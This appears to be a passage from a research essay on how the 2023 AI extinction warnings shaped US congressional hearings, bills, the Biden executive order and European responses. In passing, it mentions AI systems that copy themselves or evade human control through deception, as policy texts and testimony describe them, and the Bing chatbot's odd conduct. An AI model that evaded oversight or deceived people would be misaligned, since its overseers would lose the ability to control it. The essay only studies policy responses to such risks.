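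She found three claims. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. In May, Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but admitted that existing systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed both among AI's productive uses without that qualification. The second was that nobody could stop AI. Dally told the subcommittee that the genie was out of the bottle, an image Booker had used in May. The third was that American companies were defending the country's values against rivals, above all China.

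Leach's second idea helps to explain how Blumenthal could accept a warning of extinction but reject the best-known remedy for it. If AI cannot be stopped, a pause is pointless, which leaves testing, licensing and research on defences. She attributes this belief to the industry's influence, and there is some support for that in the May hearing, where Altman and Montgomery both opposed a pause. But Marcus, who distrusted the big companies, also thought a pause unrealistic, and Booker's practical objection about enforcement did not come from any company.

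Her account of the witnesses is less reliable. She writes that they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but she also gives the total as 21, and her appendix names 21 people. Eight of them have only a technology-industry label. Adding Marcus and Bengio, whom she labels as both academic and industrial, makes ten, and adding Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who used to work at Google, makes eleven. Industry representatives were therefore about half of the participants at most, and counting Bengio, who ran an academic institute, as industry is debatable. Their share was larger at the three hearings in 2023, where five of the nine witnesses were company executives.

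Leach coded for beliefs that rested on older visions of technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, and she does not report how often any theme occurred. Extinction is not one of her three themes, but that does not mean it was rare, since she was not looking for warnings of catastrophe. Some of her readings also go further than the transcripts allow. She writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow development or limit the companies' power, yet in May Altman asked for an agency that could take away a company's licence, and in July Blumenthal wanted a licensing regime. She quotes Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way" of doing things as an example of nationalism, but Klobuchar was asking for guardrails and wanted the United States to write some before other countries did.

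### The Insight Forums

In June 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for a technology changing so fast. He announced a series of private meetings between senators and experts, companies, unions and campaigners, intended to speed up bipartisan agreement on legislation. Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich hosted the meetings with him. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended and includes participants' accounts of the discussions.

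Schumer's original plan had ten subjects, one of which was "guarding against doomsday scenarios". The others included innovation, copyright, the workforce, national security and privacy. The Senate leadership had therefore put extinction on its agenda within weeks of the extinction statement, but gave it no more room than copyright. Of the 108 people who attended the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities.

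The doomsday session, the eighth of nine forums, took place on the morning of 6 December. The seventeen participants included Bengio and Russell, senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado also attended, as did a trade union official and researchers who studied AI's effects on society. Schumer first gave each participant up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence. "P(doom)" is slang among AI researchers for a personal estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The participants spent the rest of the first hour on risks and the second on what to do about them.

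Some of those present found it surreal to hear the term in the Senate. Bourgon, whose estimate was in double digits, was encouraged that senators were taking the question seriously. Russell refused to give a number because he thought the outcome depended on decisions people had yet to make. He told Miller that several participants had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with money at stake. This is one participant's account of a private meeting, and Russell had signed the pause letter, but it complicates the suspicion that companies encourage talk of extinction out of self-interest.

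By most accounts, the discussion was calmer than its title suggested. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the danger with other unproven risks, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole, but still found the meeting constructive. Participants discussed whether large firms were using the alarm to win rules that would keep out competitors, and several told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea. Okezue Bell, who runs the youth technology group Fidutam, reported that many speakers thought work on discrimination and disinformation would also reduce the larger dangers. Participants disagreed most over whether general intelligence should be the main doomsday concern.

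The session drew more guests and staff than usual, but only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of it. Five came to the forum on national security the same day. Eleven had come to at least one of the two forums on 8 November, which covered elections and privacy. Attendance depends on more than senators' interest in a topic, but election rules also affected them more directly.

### Invitations and vocabulary

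The clearest evidence that the warnings affected who testified comes from Blumenthal, who in May praised Altman for calling attention to AI's dangers as well as its promise, and said that this was why the subcommittee had wanted him there. Altman would probably have been invited anyway, as the head of the company that made ChatGPT. Hawley said that they could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The July panel is harder to explain by products alone, because Bengio and Russell did not sell chatbots. Apart from expertise, what they had in common with Amodei was that they had publicly warned about catastrophe.

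The warnings changed how lawmakers talked about AI, but mostly in a few cases. Blumenthal went from talking about jobs to talking about superhuman AI in ten weeks, and Schumer asked for estimates of the probability of doom. Hawley was Blumenthal's closest partner on AI and heard the same testimony in July, but his stated priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security. When he compared AI with the atom bomb in May, his concern was whether people would use the technology well.

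### What the proposals kept

By July Blumenthal wanted licences for high-risk development, independent testing, a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, and research on systems that escape control. Fear of catastrophe helps explain all four. He also wanted limits on AI in elections, watermarks, and access to data for researchers, which addressed present harms. Testing served both purposes, and Amodei recommended it partly for that reason. He told the subcommittee that a testing regime built to detect misinformation could later be used to detect biological risks and models that copy themselves.

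After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees "to actually step in". In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a nonbinding roadmap for the Senate's committees. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. It encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards, and asked committees to work out when the law should require tests before release. It did not propose the licensing agency that Altman, Bengio and Blumenthal had supported.

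The roadmap addressed the extinction warnings mainly by asking for further study. It asked committees to define artificial general intelligence more precisely, estimate how likely it was and how great its risks would be, and develop a policy based on the answers.

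## Did the warnings change which bills were introduced?

Members of Congress introduced 181 bills mentioning AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, and Congress passed one. State legislators introduced 150 such bills, up from 61, and 38 became law. These counts come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). According to the report, the federal count rose probably because lawmakers were responding to greater public awareness of AI and to the growing capabilities of technologies "such as ChatGPT". This explanation does not mention the extinction warnings, and it is an informed guess, since the report does not test one cause against another. The bills' subjects and dates are better evidence of the warnings' influence than the total is.

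### What the count includes and misses

The Index's staff search legislative databases for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Like the search behind the 2021 edition's figures, this one catches bills that mention AI only in passing. The staff grade enacted laws by how much they concern AI, and of the 28 they found worldwide for 2023, only two were mainly about it. They publish no such grades for the 181 federal proposals, so the Index doesn't show how many of those were mainly about AI. A House bill and its Senate companion also have separate numbers, so the same proposal can appear twice.

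The search misses bills that describe the technology in other words, such as "automated decision systems". It also misses proposals that senators published without drafting a bill, including the year's most ambitious one. A law that absorbs several smaller AI bills counts as one law. The Index gives the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as an example.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) later lowered the 2023 count of federal bills from 181 to 171, without explaining why, and raised the count of state laws from 38 to 49. The state count probably rose because the staff had begun adding laws from a commercial tracker, even those that lacked the exact phrase. Federal bills roughly doubled on either count.

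An annual total cannot show whether bills became more frequent after the press first reported the pause letter on 29 March or after the extinction statement of 30 May. State calendars help a little. Virginia enacted five AI laws in 2023, but its regular session ended in February, before the letter. Maryland enacted three, and its session ended on 10 April, twelve days after the first news reports. The letter can hardly explain those eight laws, which were about a fifth of the original state total.

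### The best-known proposals

The table sorts the year's best-known proposals by the danger they addressed. The first three concern catastrophe and the rest concern present harms.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Date (2023) | Danger | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act | Senator Ed Markey; Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck | 26 April | AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Lapsed |
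| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | Senators Markey and Ted Budd | 19 July | AI helping people make biological weapons | Lapsed |
| Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley | 8 September | Untested powerful models, among other things | No bill in that Congress |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | 14 June | Companies escaping liability for what their AI produces | Lapsed |
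| Jobs of the Future Act | Representative Darren Soto | 6 July | Lost jobs | Lapsed |
| AI Labeling Act | Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy | 27 July | Undisclosed AI-generated content | Lapsed |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Senators Amy Klobuchar and Hawley | 12 September | Deepfakes of federal candidates | Lapsed |

Many bills fit neither group. On 22 March, the date on the pause letter, House members introduced a bill to make it easier for the Pentagon to buy AI tools that defend its networks. Other bills would have trained federal managers in AI, given researchers access to computing power, or applied AI to algal blooms and rail safety.

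### Catastrophe without rogue machines

The nuclear bill would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon or selects a target for one without meaningful human control. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) presented the bill as a response to growing concern about unregulated AI. The timing is consistent with that, since the sponsors announced it four weeks after the pause letter made the news.

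The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) opens with nine findings that give the sponsors' reasons for the bill. They cite a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and a State Department declaration of 16 February 2023. None mentions the pause letter or superhuman AI. Under the Nuclear Posture Review, U.S. policy was already to keep a human "in the loop", so the bill would mainly have turned existing policy into law. Public alarm may have persuaded the sponsors to introduce it that spring, but the idea came from arms-control specialists.

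The biosecurity bill would have had the federal official responsible for public health emergencies assess whether people could use AI, including openly available models, to develop dangerous pathogens. Dario Amodei described a similar danger to Blumenthal's subcommittee, but he testified on 25 July, six days after the date the Index gives for the bill. The extinction statement had named pandemics beside AI as a global priority seven weeks before the bill, so some influence is possible. The bill would have produced only risk assessments, with no limits on what companies could build.

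Both bills concern people who misuse AI or give it too much responsibility. Neither addresses the distinctive fear in the pause letter, that AI could escape human control.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework, an outline of about a page, on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) has five parts, and only the first, on licensing, owes much to the fear of catastrophe. An independent body would register and license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks, control its data and report serious incidents. The body could audit applicants,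 and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers.

The framework combined the licences Altman had proposed for the most powerful models with the rules for risky uses that IBM's Christina Montgomery had preferred in May. Its example of a powerful model was GPT-4, which was already on the market and had been the pause letter's benchmark.

The other four parts read like a summary of the senators' remarks about present harms. The framework would let people sue AI companies for breaches of privacy and civil rights, and would directly ban sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and election interference. It would restrict exports of advanced models and chips to China and Russia, require watermarks on deepfakes, and limit children's exposure to generative AI. One part calls for "safety brakes", defined as telling people when AI is making decisions about them and giving them a right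 to human review, though the term sounds like a defence against a runaway system.

In July, Blumenthal had also wanted a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, and research on systems that escape human control. Neither is in the framework. Part of the change may be due to working with Hawley, who had different priorities. Blumenthal's own emphasis had also moved back to jobs. On 12 September, in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled asking Altman about his greatest fear and said that his own nightmare was "massive unemployment", which he added the framework did not deal with directly. He did not mention a machine creating a virus by itself, as he had in July.

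The warnings contributed most clearly to the framework's licensing scheme, but that scheme had other sources too. Altman had proposed licences as the head of a company that would hold one, and Peter Welch's bill for a digital regulator dated from 2022. Blumenthal told the hearing that he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year, but the year ended without a bill.

### Older bills on present harms

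Most of the bills' ideas about present harms were older than the warnings. In 2019, Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced the first bill to require watermarks and disclosures on deepfakes. Lenhart (2024), in *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*, counts six proposals in 2023 that would require some kind of disclosure about AI-generated content. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the risks of automated decisions and would create a 25-person technology bureau in the Federal Trade Commission, was also a reintroduction.

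The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 144-page compromise from 2022, would have required companies to assess their algorithms' effects on civil rights. The bill struggled in 2023. Lenhart writes that the House committee responsible for it had more new members than any other, and that they came to the text with ChatGPT in mind and new questions about whether companies could train models on public data. She thinks privacy, competition and social media bills struggled for attention because lawmakers started over on AI. Her complaint is about the novelty of generative AI, not the extinction warnings.

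Lenhart does describe one news story that reached Congress. In February 2023 the New York Times ran a front-page conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which had told him it loved him. Lenhart had seen technology journalism catch lawmakers' attention before, "but this was different". A few weeks later, she recalls, many news outlets began saying that Congress was behind on AI, although it already had dozens of relevant proposals before it.

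This is one former staff member's memory, but it comes from inside the institution and concerns the relevant weeks. The story she remembers was about a product behaving strangely, and it came before the pause letter. Her account also suggests that the number of bills rose so quickly because members could introduce one when reporters accused them of falling behind.

### Ted Lieu

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, signed the extinction statement and sponsored AI bills in the same year. If the warnings influenced which bills were introduced, his bills should be among those affected.

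| Date | What Lieu did or signed |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2023 | Published a New York Times article asking Congress to regulate AI |
| 26 January | Introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written |
| 26 April | Introduced the nuclear launch bill with Beyer, Buck and Markey |
| 30 May | Appeared among the signatories of the extinction statement |
| 20 June | Introduced the National AI Commission Act with Buck and Anna Eshoo |

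*Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023) quotes the January article's warning that unregulated AI could push society towards "a more dystopian future". ChatGPT drafted the resolution from a two-sentence prompt. The mild text asked the House to support making AI safe and ethical, protecting privacy, and sharing the benefits widely. Lieu's campaign, which was also about ChatGPT, began two months before the pause letter.

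The nuclear bill came nearly five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. Only the National AI Commission Act came after Lieu signed the statement, three weeks later. It would have created a commission to recommend how the country should regulate AI, reduce its risks and keep its lead in research. Three weeks is enough time to introduce a bill, but Lieu had already promised legislation for such a commission in his January article. He also sponsored a bill to limit police use of facial recognition, a present harm unrelated to extinction.

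Lieu was already interested in AI when he signed the statement, and there is no sign that signing changed what he proposed. His signature gave the organisers a member of Congress near the top of their list. It may also have helped Lieu, since he could point to company heads and Turing Award winners who shared his concern.

Roll Call's June 2024 article *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reports that Lieu was still worried about existential risk. He and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, had put a requirement for human involvement in nuclear launches into the annual defence bill that a House committee had just approved. Lieu said that preventing AI from giving instructions for chemical or biological weapons could get "very complicated" and that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data". He was convinced the problem was serious and sat on the House's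 AI task force, but he still had no proposal to introduce. This fits John Kingdon's account of agendas, since Lieu could act on nuclear weapons, where he had a finished proposal.

### Why so many bills and so few laws

Introducing a bill takes little effort. A sponsor can issue a press release the same day, whether or not a committee ever looks at the text, and supporters will usually credit the effort. An outline such as the Blumenthal-Hawley framework takes even less work, because it leaves the hardest drafting for later. The number of bills doubled in 2023, but hearing activity grew faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 131 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI that year, about seven times the 18 in the year before.

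Introducing a bill takes little effort, which makes the number of bills a poor guide to how much lawmakers cared but makes the absence of a bill more revealing. Any member who accepted the pause letter's main demand could have introduced a moratorium on training without persuading anyone else. Lenhart's review of the year's proposals lists bans on AI in nuclear launches and on deceptive election media, but no moratorium. She remarks that approval before sale was "currently missing from the dialogue in Congress". She overlooks the framework, which made a licence conditional on testing before release, but she was right that the idea had hardly reached the bills.

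Part of the gap between 181 proposals and one law is due to timing, since bills stay alive until a Congress ends and those from 2023 could still pass in 2024. The Index counts 221 more proposals and four more laws in 2024. Using its revised figure for 2023, that makes 392 proposals and five laws over the whole Congress, or about one law for every 78 bills. The rate for bills on all subjects in the second half of the twentieth century was about one in 22. This Congress passed unusually few laws of any kind, so AI bills may not have done much worse than others.

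Committee reports are a stricter test than bills because they normally need a majority's agreement. The Index found 48 reports from 2023 that mentioned AI. The appropriations committees, which write spending bills, produced 16. Neither chamber's Judiciary Committee produced any, although a Senate Judiciary subcommittee had heard the year's fullest testimony about extinction.

The Index does not name the one bill that passed in 2023. It was most likely the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress completed that December. According to Lenhart, the act set up a competition for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content, created a council to oversee ethical guidance and reduce unintended bias in the Pentagon's systems, and required the department to assess whether its AI met a testing standard. These provisions dealt with present harms and the reliability of the government's own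 tools, and they became law as small parts of a bill that Congress passes every year. Markey had tried a similar route for the nuclear launch bill by offering it as an amendment, Fox News reported.

The senators who kept working on AI catastrophe mostly described it as a national security problem. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of only the largest models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney told Roll Call that the proposal was unlikely to pass that year because Congress moved "as slow as molasses". The findings of another Senate bill from the same Congress cite testimony from a September 2023 hearing on threats to national security and describe terrorists and hostile states using AI to cause widespread harm.

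Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce a bill to test advanced AI for loss of control until September 2025. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy programme before release, and would penalise those that refuse. The tests would cover weaponisation and loss of control, and the department would help plan how to regulate "artificial superintelligence". Hawley still presented the bill in his older terms, saying that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI" (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

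## Did the warnings shape what the White House did?

On 30 March 2023, the day after Time published Yudkowsky's argument that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at the White House press briefing. He first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, answered that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles from October 2022, already addressed the challenges the letter raised.

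Doocy then said that an expert was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" He went on, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said five times that the administration had a "comprehensive process", and thanked him for "the drama". The White House transcript marks laughter in the room four times during the exchange, and also marks Jean-Pierre laughing. The next reporter, who wanted to ask about an American journalist Russia had just detained, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

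Yudkowsky's article is the clearest case of a single article reaching the executive branch within a day, but it did so through a reporter's question and produced no new policy. Fox News asked the National Security Council for its view of the proposed moratorium and had received no answer after more than 24 hours. Jean-Pierre had also shifted the subject to the administration's existing Blueprint, whose five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated decisions. Only the first could plausibly cover Yudkowsky's fear.

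The press also misreported the exchange. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, gave the wrong day for the briefing and said Jean-Pierre was responding to a letter from Yudkowsky's institute, when the letter came from the Future of Life Institute.

### April to June

Within a week Biden had taken up the subject. Zeke Miller (2023) reported the president's warning for the Associated Press on 5 April, in *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. By then, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had been in the news for three days.

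The White House (2023) readout of the meeting listed risks to "safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, and democratic values". Harris's *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023) lists similar risks. Neither mentions extinction or the loss of human control, although Altman and Amodei both signed the extinction statement later that month. Biden stopped by and told the four CEOs that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". According to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*, he also said he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society.

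The company heads promised little that day beyond further talks. CFO Dive reported that several firms, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to a public evaluation of their systems at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas.

On 31 May, a day after the extinction statement, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. The question came near the end of about forty minutes on Ukraine, China, North Korea and other topics. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records no laughter this time. Kirby spoke of promise and peril, pointed to the meeting with company heads, and concluded that "we're taking this extremely seriously".

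The striking contrast with March is weak evidence that anyone in the administration had changed their mind. Doocy had asked his question partly for laughs and quoted one man, while Kirby's questioner could cite a long list of experts. Jean-Pierre had also said "very seriously" in March, once the laughter died down, and Kirby announced nothing new.

The next day Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that some scientists "are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". This worry is close to the fear of losing control expressed in the pause letter. Fox News reported that Biden attributed it to eight leading scientists he had met in the Oval Office, so he may not have got the idea from newspapers.

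President Biden met another eight experts, from universities and advocacy groups, in San Francisco on 20 June. Boak (2023), previewing the event for the Associated Press, attributed the administration's interest to the sudden emergence of ChatGPT and similar tools.

### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July seven companies came to the White House to announce eight commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has them promising to:

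- test their models for dangerous abilities, partly with outside experts
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
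- prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The first commitment lists dangers that testers should consider: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the ability to control physical systems, "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves", and societal risks such as bias. Self-copying belongs with the extinction warnings because a program that can copy itself is harder to switch off. At the Senate hearing in May, Altman had suggested testing for it, so the idea could have come from the companies as easily as from the press.

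The commitments that mention particular models, including the testing promise, apply only to models more powerful overall than those then on the market, such as GPT-4. The pause letter had set nearly the same threshold, but the White House asked companies only to test such models before releasing them.

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the official fact sheet, which mentions biosecurity, cybersecurity and "broader societal effects" but leaves out self-copying. Someone who read only this summary would have found little trace of the warnings. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), kept the full list of dangers, but companies were asked to consider each one only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

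The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the White House said in its fact sheet that it was already preparing an executive order.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and does not contain the word "extinction". Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security.

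The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) comes closest to an extinction warning in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". It defines the term as a large general-purpose model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for people without expertise to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The pause letter had raised the same concern about losing control of AI.

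Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies developing such models to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, those results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

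A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computing power as a temporary test. It covered any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second also had to report it. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the main threshold. The Commerce Department could change these figures. Because they measure computing power rather than danger, a smaller model with dangerous abilities could have stayed below them.

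The order imposed only a duty to report. It did not require licences or a pause, and it gave the government no new power to block a model that did badly in its tests. Altman had asked senators for more than this in May.

The biological provisions were more detailed. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend rules for training and releasing risky models. The Defense Department had to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies. The White House science office had to write a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen for dangerous orders and suspicious customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. This requirement would reduce the danger of an engineered pandemic whether or not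 AI was involved.

### The parts on present harms

Most of the order was about other things, including visas for skilled workers, research funding and the government's own hiring. Several long sections dealt with damage that AI was already causing or clearly enabling.

| Subject | Main instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Report on AI's effects on the labour market; publish best practices for employers | 180 days |
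| Criminal justice | Report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting | 365 days |
| Hiring | Publish guidance on discrimination for federal contractors | 365 days |
| Housing | Issue guidance on tenant-screening systems | 180 days |
| Fake media | Report on ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated content | 240 days |
| Fraud | Independent regulators "encouraged" to consider using their existing powers | None |
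| Privacy | Review the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers | None |

Most of these instructions were for officials to produce reports or guidance. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who had helped write the administration's AI principles, told the Associated Press that one of the hardest questions was what to do about police and border agencies' use of AI. The order called for a study of AI in criminal justice, due in a year.

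The order set firmer rules for the government's own use of AI. It required the White House budget office to set minimum practices for any federal system that affected people's rights or safety, such as checking for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use, and giving them a human review of harmful decisions. According to the order, some of these practices came from the Blueprint and from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order also cites a February 2023 order on racial equity and a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government. All four documents predate the pause letter, so extinction warnings aren't needed to explain the sections on rights.

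The reporting duty was the only new obligation that the order placed directly on AI developers, and it applied to powerful future models, as the warnings had urged. The order's reference to models that evade human control is hard to trace to the Blueprint or to ordinary worries about chatbots. Amodei's July testimony on biological attacks may have encouraged the order's biological provisions, but the order told officials to build the DNA screening framework on existing government guidance.

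This pattern fits John Kingdon's account of agendas fairly well, in which proposals are finished before there is an opportunity to adopt them. Officials already had the Blueprint when they wrote about discrimination. For catastrophic risks, they had the July commitments, in which seven companies had already agreed to the testing that the order now required them to report. The pause never became a proposal the White House was willing to consider.

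### What moved the president

The fullest account of Biden's motives is the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), which was published the day he signed and drew on interviews with his aides. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace". Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media. His science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. A final session on the order, planned for 30 minutes, had lasted 70.

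Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry, and heard software clone a voice from three seconds of recording. He worried about older people getting calls from scammers who sounded like their relatives. Boak and O'Brien write that the fakes led him to prioritise labels and watermarks, and the order has a section on those.

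Reed had also watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* with the president at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. "If he hadn't already been concerned" before the film, Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". Other outlets gave the film a larger role. Fortune (2023) wrote that the fictional AI "helped inspire" the order, and The Independent ran the headline *Biden’s AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night*. Reed had been joking about a president who was already concerned. The film opened in July 2023, and by 21 July the White House had announced that it was working on the order, so the film cannot have started the process.

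The rest of the account also deserves some caution, because Zients and Reed worked for Biden and had reason to present him as curious and decisive on the day of a major announcement. An official who briefed reporters anonymously was imprecise even about the order's deadlines, saying they ran from 90 to 365 days. The text has deadlines as short as 30 days and as long as 540.

The details about deepfakes and cloned voices are easier to believe, because they are specific and match provisions in the order. They also concern fraud and deception, and a White House eager to look far-sighted had no special reason to emphasise those over catastrophe. The aides' published remarks mention neither open letter. The letters could still have had an effect, since staff who had read them could have shaped the technical sections without the president's involvement.

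Boak and O'Brien also report significant pressure from the administration's allies, including unions and civil rights groups, to deal with real-world harms. The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met officials, and Harris had met separately with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. These groups wanted roughly what the sections on workers and discrimination contain, and their influence is at least as well documented as that of the extinction warnings.

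### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. It had lasted less than fifteen months. Days later, another Trump order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required three senior White House advisers to review all agency policies, regulations and other actions under the revoked order.

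That review was necessary because revoking an order does not undo work that agencies have finished. All the deadlines of a year or less had passed by then, so most of the one-off reports and guidance were already due. Shortly after the order, the Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the institute also continued, under a new name from June 2025. The developers' reporting duty was more vulnerable because it depended on a continuing instruction from the president. The Defense Production Act remained law, but the order directing the Commerce Department to require these reports under it had been revoked.

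The July 2023 commitments were never part of the order, and revoking it did not cancel them, though only the companies can enforce them.

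## How did lawmakers in Britain and the European Union respond?

The European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021, nearly two years before the pause letter. Britain had no AI bill in spring 2023, and its ministers did not want one. Lawmakers in both places heard the same warnings that year, so comparing them is a reasonable test of John Kingdon's idea that new warnings lead to binding rules only where someone has already drafted them.

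### Twelve members of the European Parliament reply to the pause letter

The reply came on 17 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). Its 12 signatories titled it "A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament", although they spoke only for themselves. All of them were involved in rewriting the AI Act. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei led the work as co-rapporteurs, eight others were shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for their political groups, and two had drafted other committees' opinions on it. The signatories came from five of the Parliament's seven groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists.

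The members named the Future of Life Institute's letter and said they shared some of its concerns, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", without specifying which. They probably meant the passages about machines replacing people and civilisation losing control, yet they also urged companies to "maintain control over the evolution" of the AI they were building.

They then endorsed the pause letter's "core message", which they took to be the need for "significant political attention", something they could provide themselves. This was a generous reading, since the letter's main demand was a six-month halt to training, which the members mentioned but did not support. Press reports made the reply sound firmer. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post quoted the members as wanting "significant political action", and TNW, a technology news site, quoted them as calling parts of the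 letter "unnecessarily alarmist".

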